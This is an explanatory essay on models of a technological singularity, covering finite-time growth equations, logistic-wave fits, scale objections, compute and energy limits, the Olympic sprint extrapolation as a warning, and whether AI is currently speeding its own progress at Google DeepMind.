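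A finite-time singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the research that doubles computer speeds. If the first doubling took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, so computer speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks real generation times would stop shrinking well before that. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to develop, and developing a better way of training models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly.

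He thinks it plausible that growth will start as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential once the loop can shrink no further, and eventually level off. Growth rates that rise from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% would fit the second of these phases, so they would not show that a singularity was coming.

### When the crossing changes the curve

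In most forecasts, nothing happens to the machine curve when it crosses the biological one. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Ihor Kendiukhov makes the crossing itself the turning point. While people design AI, its level grows according to

dA/dt = kIA

where I is the intelligence of the human engineers. Since I is constant, this growth is exponential. Once A reaches I, machines become the better engineers, so A takes the place of I and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA².

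To put dates on this, Kendiukhov assumed that processor performance doubles every 18 months. He took 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the brain and 10¹⁷ for the best computers of the time, a hundredfold gap. Machines would close the gap in ten years, and their performance would reach infinity 2.2 years later. Counting from 2019, he put the singularity at around 2030. He regarded this date as a lower bound, because the gap is probably larger, returns may be lower, and matching the brain's speed does not produce the brain's intelligence.

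Processor speed is a poor measure of A because it puts the model's first date too early. With Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the fastest computers would have matched it in about 2009, and the singularity would have followed in 2011. Computers evidently did not become better AI engineers than people at that point. Walsh also sees no reason why the human level in particular should be a tipping point. Kendiukhov partly agrees, allowing that the change could begin earlier if AI becomes good at designing AI before it matches people at everything else.

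He then added random fluctuations to the square-law phase. In one set of simulations, the curve shot up after 25 steps without fluctuations, but with them it took between 25 and 200 steps, and in some runs it never shot up. Moderate fluctuations could also make this growth look exponential, so an apparently steady trend is only weak evidence that no feedback has begun.

### Waves that level off

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models the history of AI as a series of overlapping logistic curves, in which each wave of technology grows, slows and levels off, and a new one takes over. The model was fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

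| Wave | Year of fastest growth | Systems added by the time it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 |

They expect the third wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. A count of AI research papers from 2008 to 2023 gave nearly the same year of fastest growth.

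The three-wave model fits the data better than a single exponential, with an R² of 0.9996 compared with 0.945. But it has ten adjustable parameters, and cumulative totals tend to give high R² values because each year's total includes all the earlier ones. The model still did better when Jin and colleagues used a score that penalises extra parameters, which supports waves as a description of the past. The fit is weaker evidence about the ceiling, because the data end just before the estimated midpoint, when a logistic curve has barely begun to bend. When Jin and colleagues fitted academic, industrial and joint projects separately, the third wave peaked in 2018, 2023 and 2022 respectively.

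A count of systems also doesn't measure how capable each one is. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, the year of the model's peak, than they did before. The waves also get much larger, with the third adding 26 times as many systems as the second. If a fourth wave begins before the third fades, the total could keep rising steeply. Kurzweil expected new chip designs to replace old ones in the same way, but the fitted curves can't show whether a fourth wave will begin in time.

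### Choice of scale, speed and intelligence

All these models assume that A measures something meaningful, so Walsh's objection about logarithmic scales applies to them. Nobody can say intelligence grows exponentially without first justifying a scale. He adds that many proponents of a technological singularity claim only exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

Ord shows that the objection is weaker against finite-time singularities. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. But other changes of scale can create or remove an infinity. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. The alternative measure 1/(1 − I) becomes infinite when the program plays perfectly, although the last small improvement barely changes its play. METR's time horizon could behave similarly. An infinite horizon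 would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but a system that achieved it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Hutter also distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. If simulated people and their simulated world both ran a thousand times faster, the people would notice no change and be no cleverer. If only the people ran faster, they could think longer about each observation and would usually make better decisions, until they ran out of useful information. In noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy, extra speed would not help.

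Any machine curve drawn in FLOP/s measures speed. Programs that search through possibilities can turn speed into better decisions, as Deep Blue did, but only if the software uses it well. Speed can also be valuable without any gain in intelligence. A machine that thinks like a competent researcher but ten times as fast could do ten years of thinking in a year, though its experiments might take as long as the researcher's.

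Walsh's other main objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's own ability to learn. In 2016 he observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. He also pointed out that a system could keep improving forever and still never pass a certain level. If each change is half as large as the last, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. Walsh still expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow.

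### Limits on money, energy and chips

Physical growth has to stop somewhere, but a limit prevents a crossing only if it lies below the biological level. The laws of physics don't rule out a machine equivalent to the brain, because the brain is a physical system that runs on 20 watts. A limit below the human level would have to come from something narrower, such as silicon chips, current training methods or a lack of suitable data, all of which Ord lists as places where growth could stall.

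Other limits slow growth without stopping it. Epoch AI's figures show that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, partly because companies keep spending more. If spending stopped growing, the same figures imply that the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years, which is how long performance per dollar takes to double. If electricity were the limit instead, total computing could grow only as fast as chips become more energy-efficient, doubling every 2.7 years.

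| Limit | Doubling time | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 7.5 |
| Constant spending | 1.7 years | 16.9 |
| Constant electricity supply | 2.7 years | 26.9 |

These rates could fall too. Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the average number of transistors in new graphics chips and expect it to level off after 2035. If adding transistors brought smaller gains, engineers could still make progress through better designs, but they would lose one of their most reliable methods. The limit Vopson described, when producing data would need all the world's power, is much further away.

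Software can improve without new factories or power stations, which is why Yudkowsky and others think a rapid feedback loop would start there. The limits of software are harder to estimate, because nobody knows how efficient the best possible software would be on existing chips.

### The women who were to outrun men in 2156

A forecast about sprinting shows how a line that fits its data well can go wrong when extended. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) plotted the winning times in the men's and women's Olympic 100 metres over the previous century. Women's times had fallen faster. Straight lines fitted both series well, and more complicated curves did not fit significantly better. The extended lines crossed at the 2156 Games, with winning times of 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95% confidence interval for the crossing date ran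 from 2064 to 2788.

The interval is so wide because the lines are close to parallel. The published times imply that men were improving by 0.011 seconds a year and women by 0.017, so the gap was closing by only 0.006 seconds a year. A small error in either slope moves the predicted crossing by centuries. This problem is smaller when comparing computers with brains, because the machine line is steep and the biological one is almost flat.

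The interval is also valid only if the trends are linear. Kenneth Rice replied in Nature that, by the same analysis, someone would run the race in less than zero seconds in about 2636. That is 150 years before the published interval ends. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, which reprints his letter, also extended the lines backwards and found that a winner in 776 BC would have needed 40 seconds, a brisk walking pace. A high-school biology class in Texas objected that the forecast extrapolated several centuries from 104 years of data, with no theory of why times improve.

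The lines predicted results well over short periods. Results from the next three Olympics all fell within the forecast's margins of error. But the women's times were slower than their line predicted, and adding them to the data delayed the predicted crossing by more than eighty years.

The choice of data also made the lines look straighter than they were. In *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, Rohrer (2024) criticises Tatem and colleagues for using one race every four years when world records can be set at many competitions. The gap in those records essentially stopped narrowing in the 1980s. A forecast published in Nature in 1992 made the same mistake when it predicted that women would overtake men in the marathon by 1998.

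Adding a limit to a fitted curve does not guarantee a better forecast. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* fitted curves that approach a fastest possible time, and concluded that women would always be slower than men, with the gap settling at about 14%. But *Expanding the Gap* found that the gap between the top 20 men and women stayed between 9.75% and 11% from 2001 to 2020, so it would still have to widen for the 14% forecast to be right.

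### Whether AI is speeding its own progress

AI systems now help to build their successors, but the effect on the pace of progress is hard to measure. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the first of four versions of Gemini 4 that Google DeepMind released between 13 October and 18 November 2026. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

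AI was already writing most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% once took as much time per change as the rest, cutting that time to zero would make the work only 1.14 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people finish the remaining changes sooner.

A month later, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps improve AI, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal (*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026), AI systems help researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee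 the process, and he did not claim that it runs by itself.

The two statements can both be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress steady without accelerating it. AI's contribution may also have grown since the October analysis. But that analysis measured progress, whereas the reports of the interview give no figures for the speed-up. The four releases in five weeks are not good evidence of a speed-up either, because the models were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, not generations that each built the next.

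METR's time horizons provide an outside check on the square law, under which the doubling time halves whenever the level doubles. The longest horizon rose about 40-fold between February 2025 and November 2026, so a doubling time of seven months would have fallen to about five days. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, which rules out feedback that strong, at least on this measure. Both doubling times would fit a power of about 1.2, but they would also fit a single switch to a faster exponential, which better training methods or higher spending could have caused without any help from AI.
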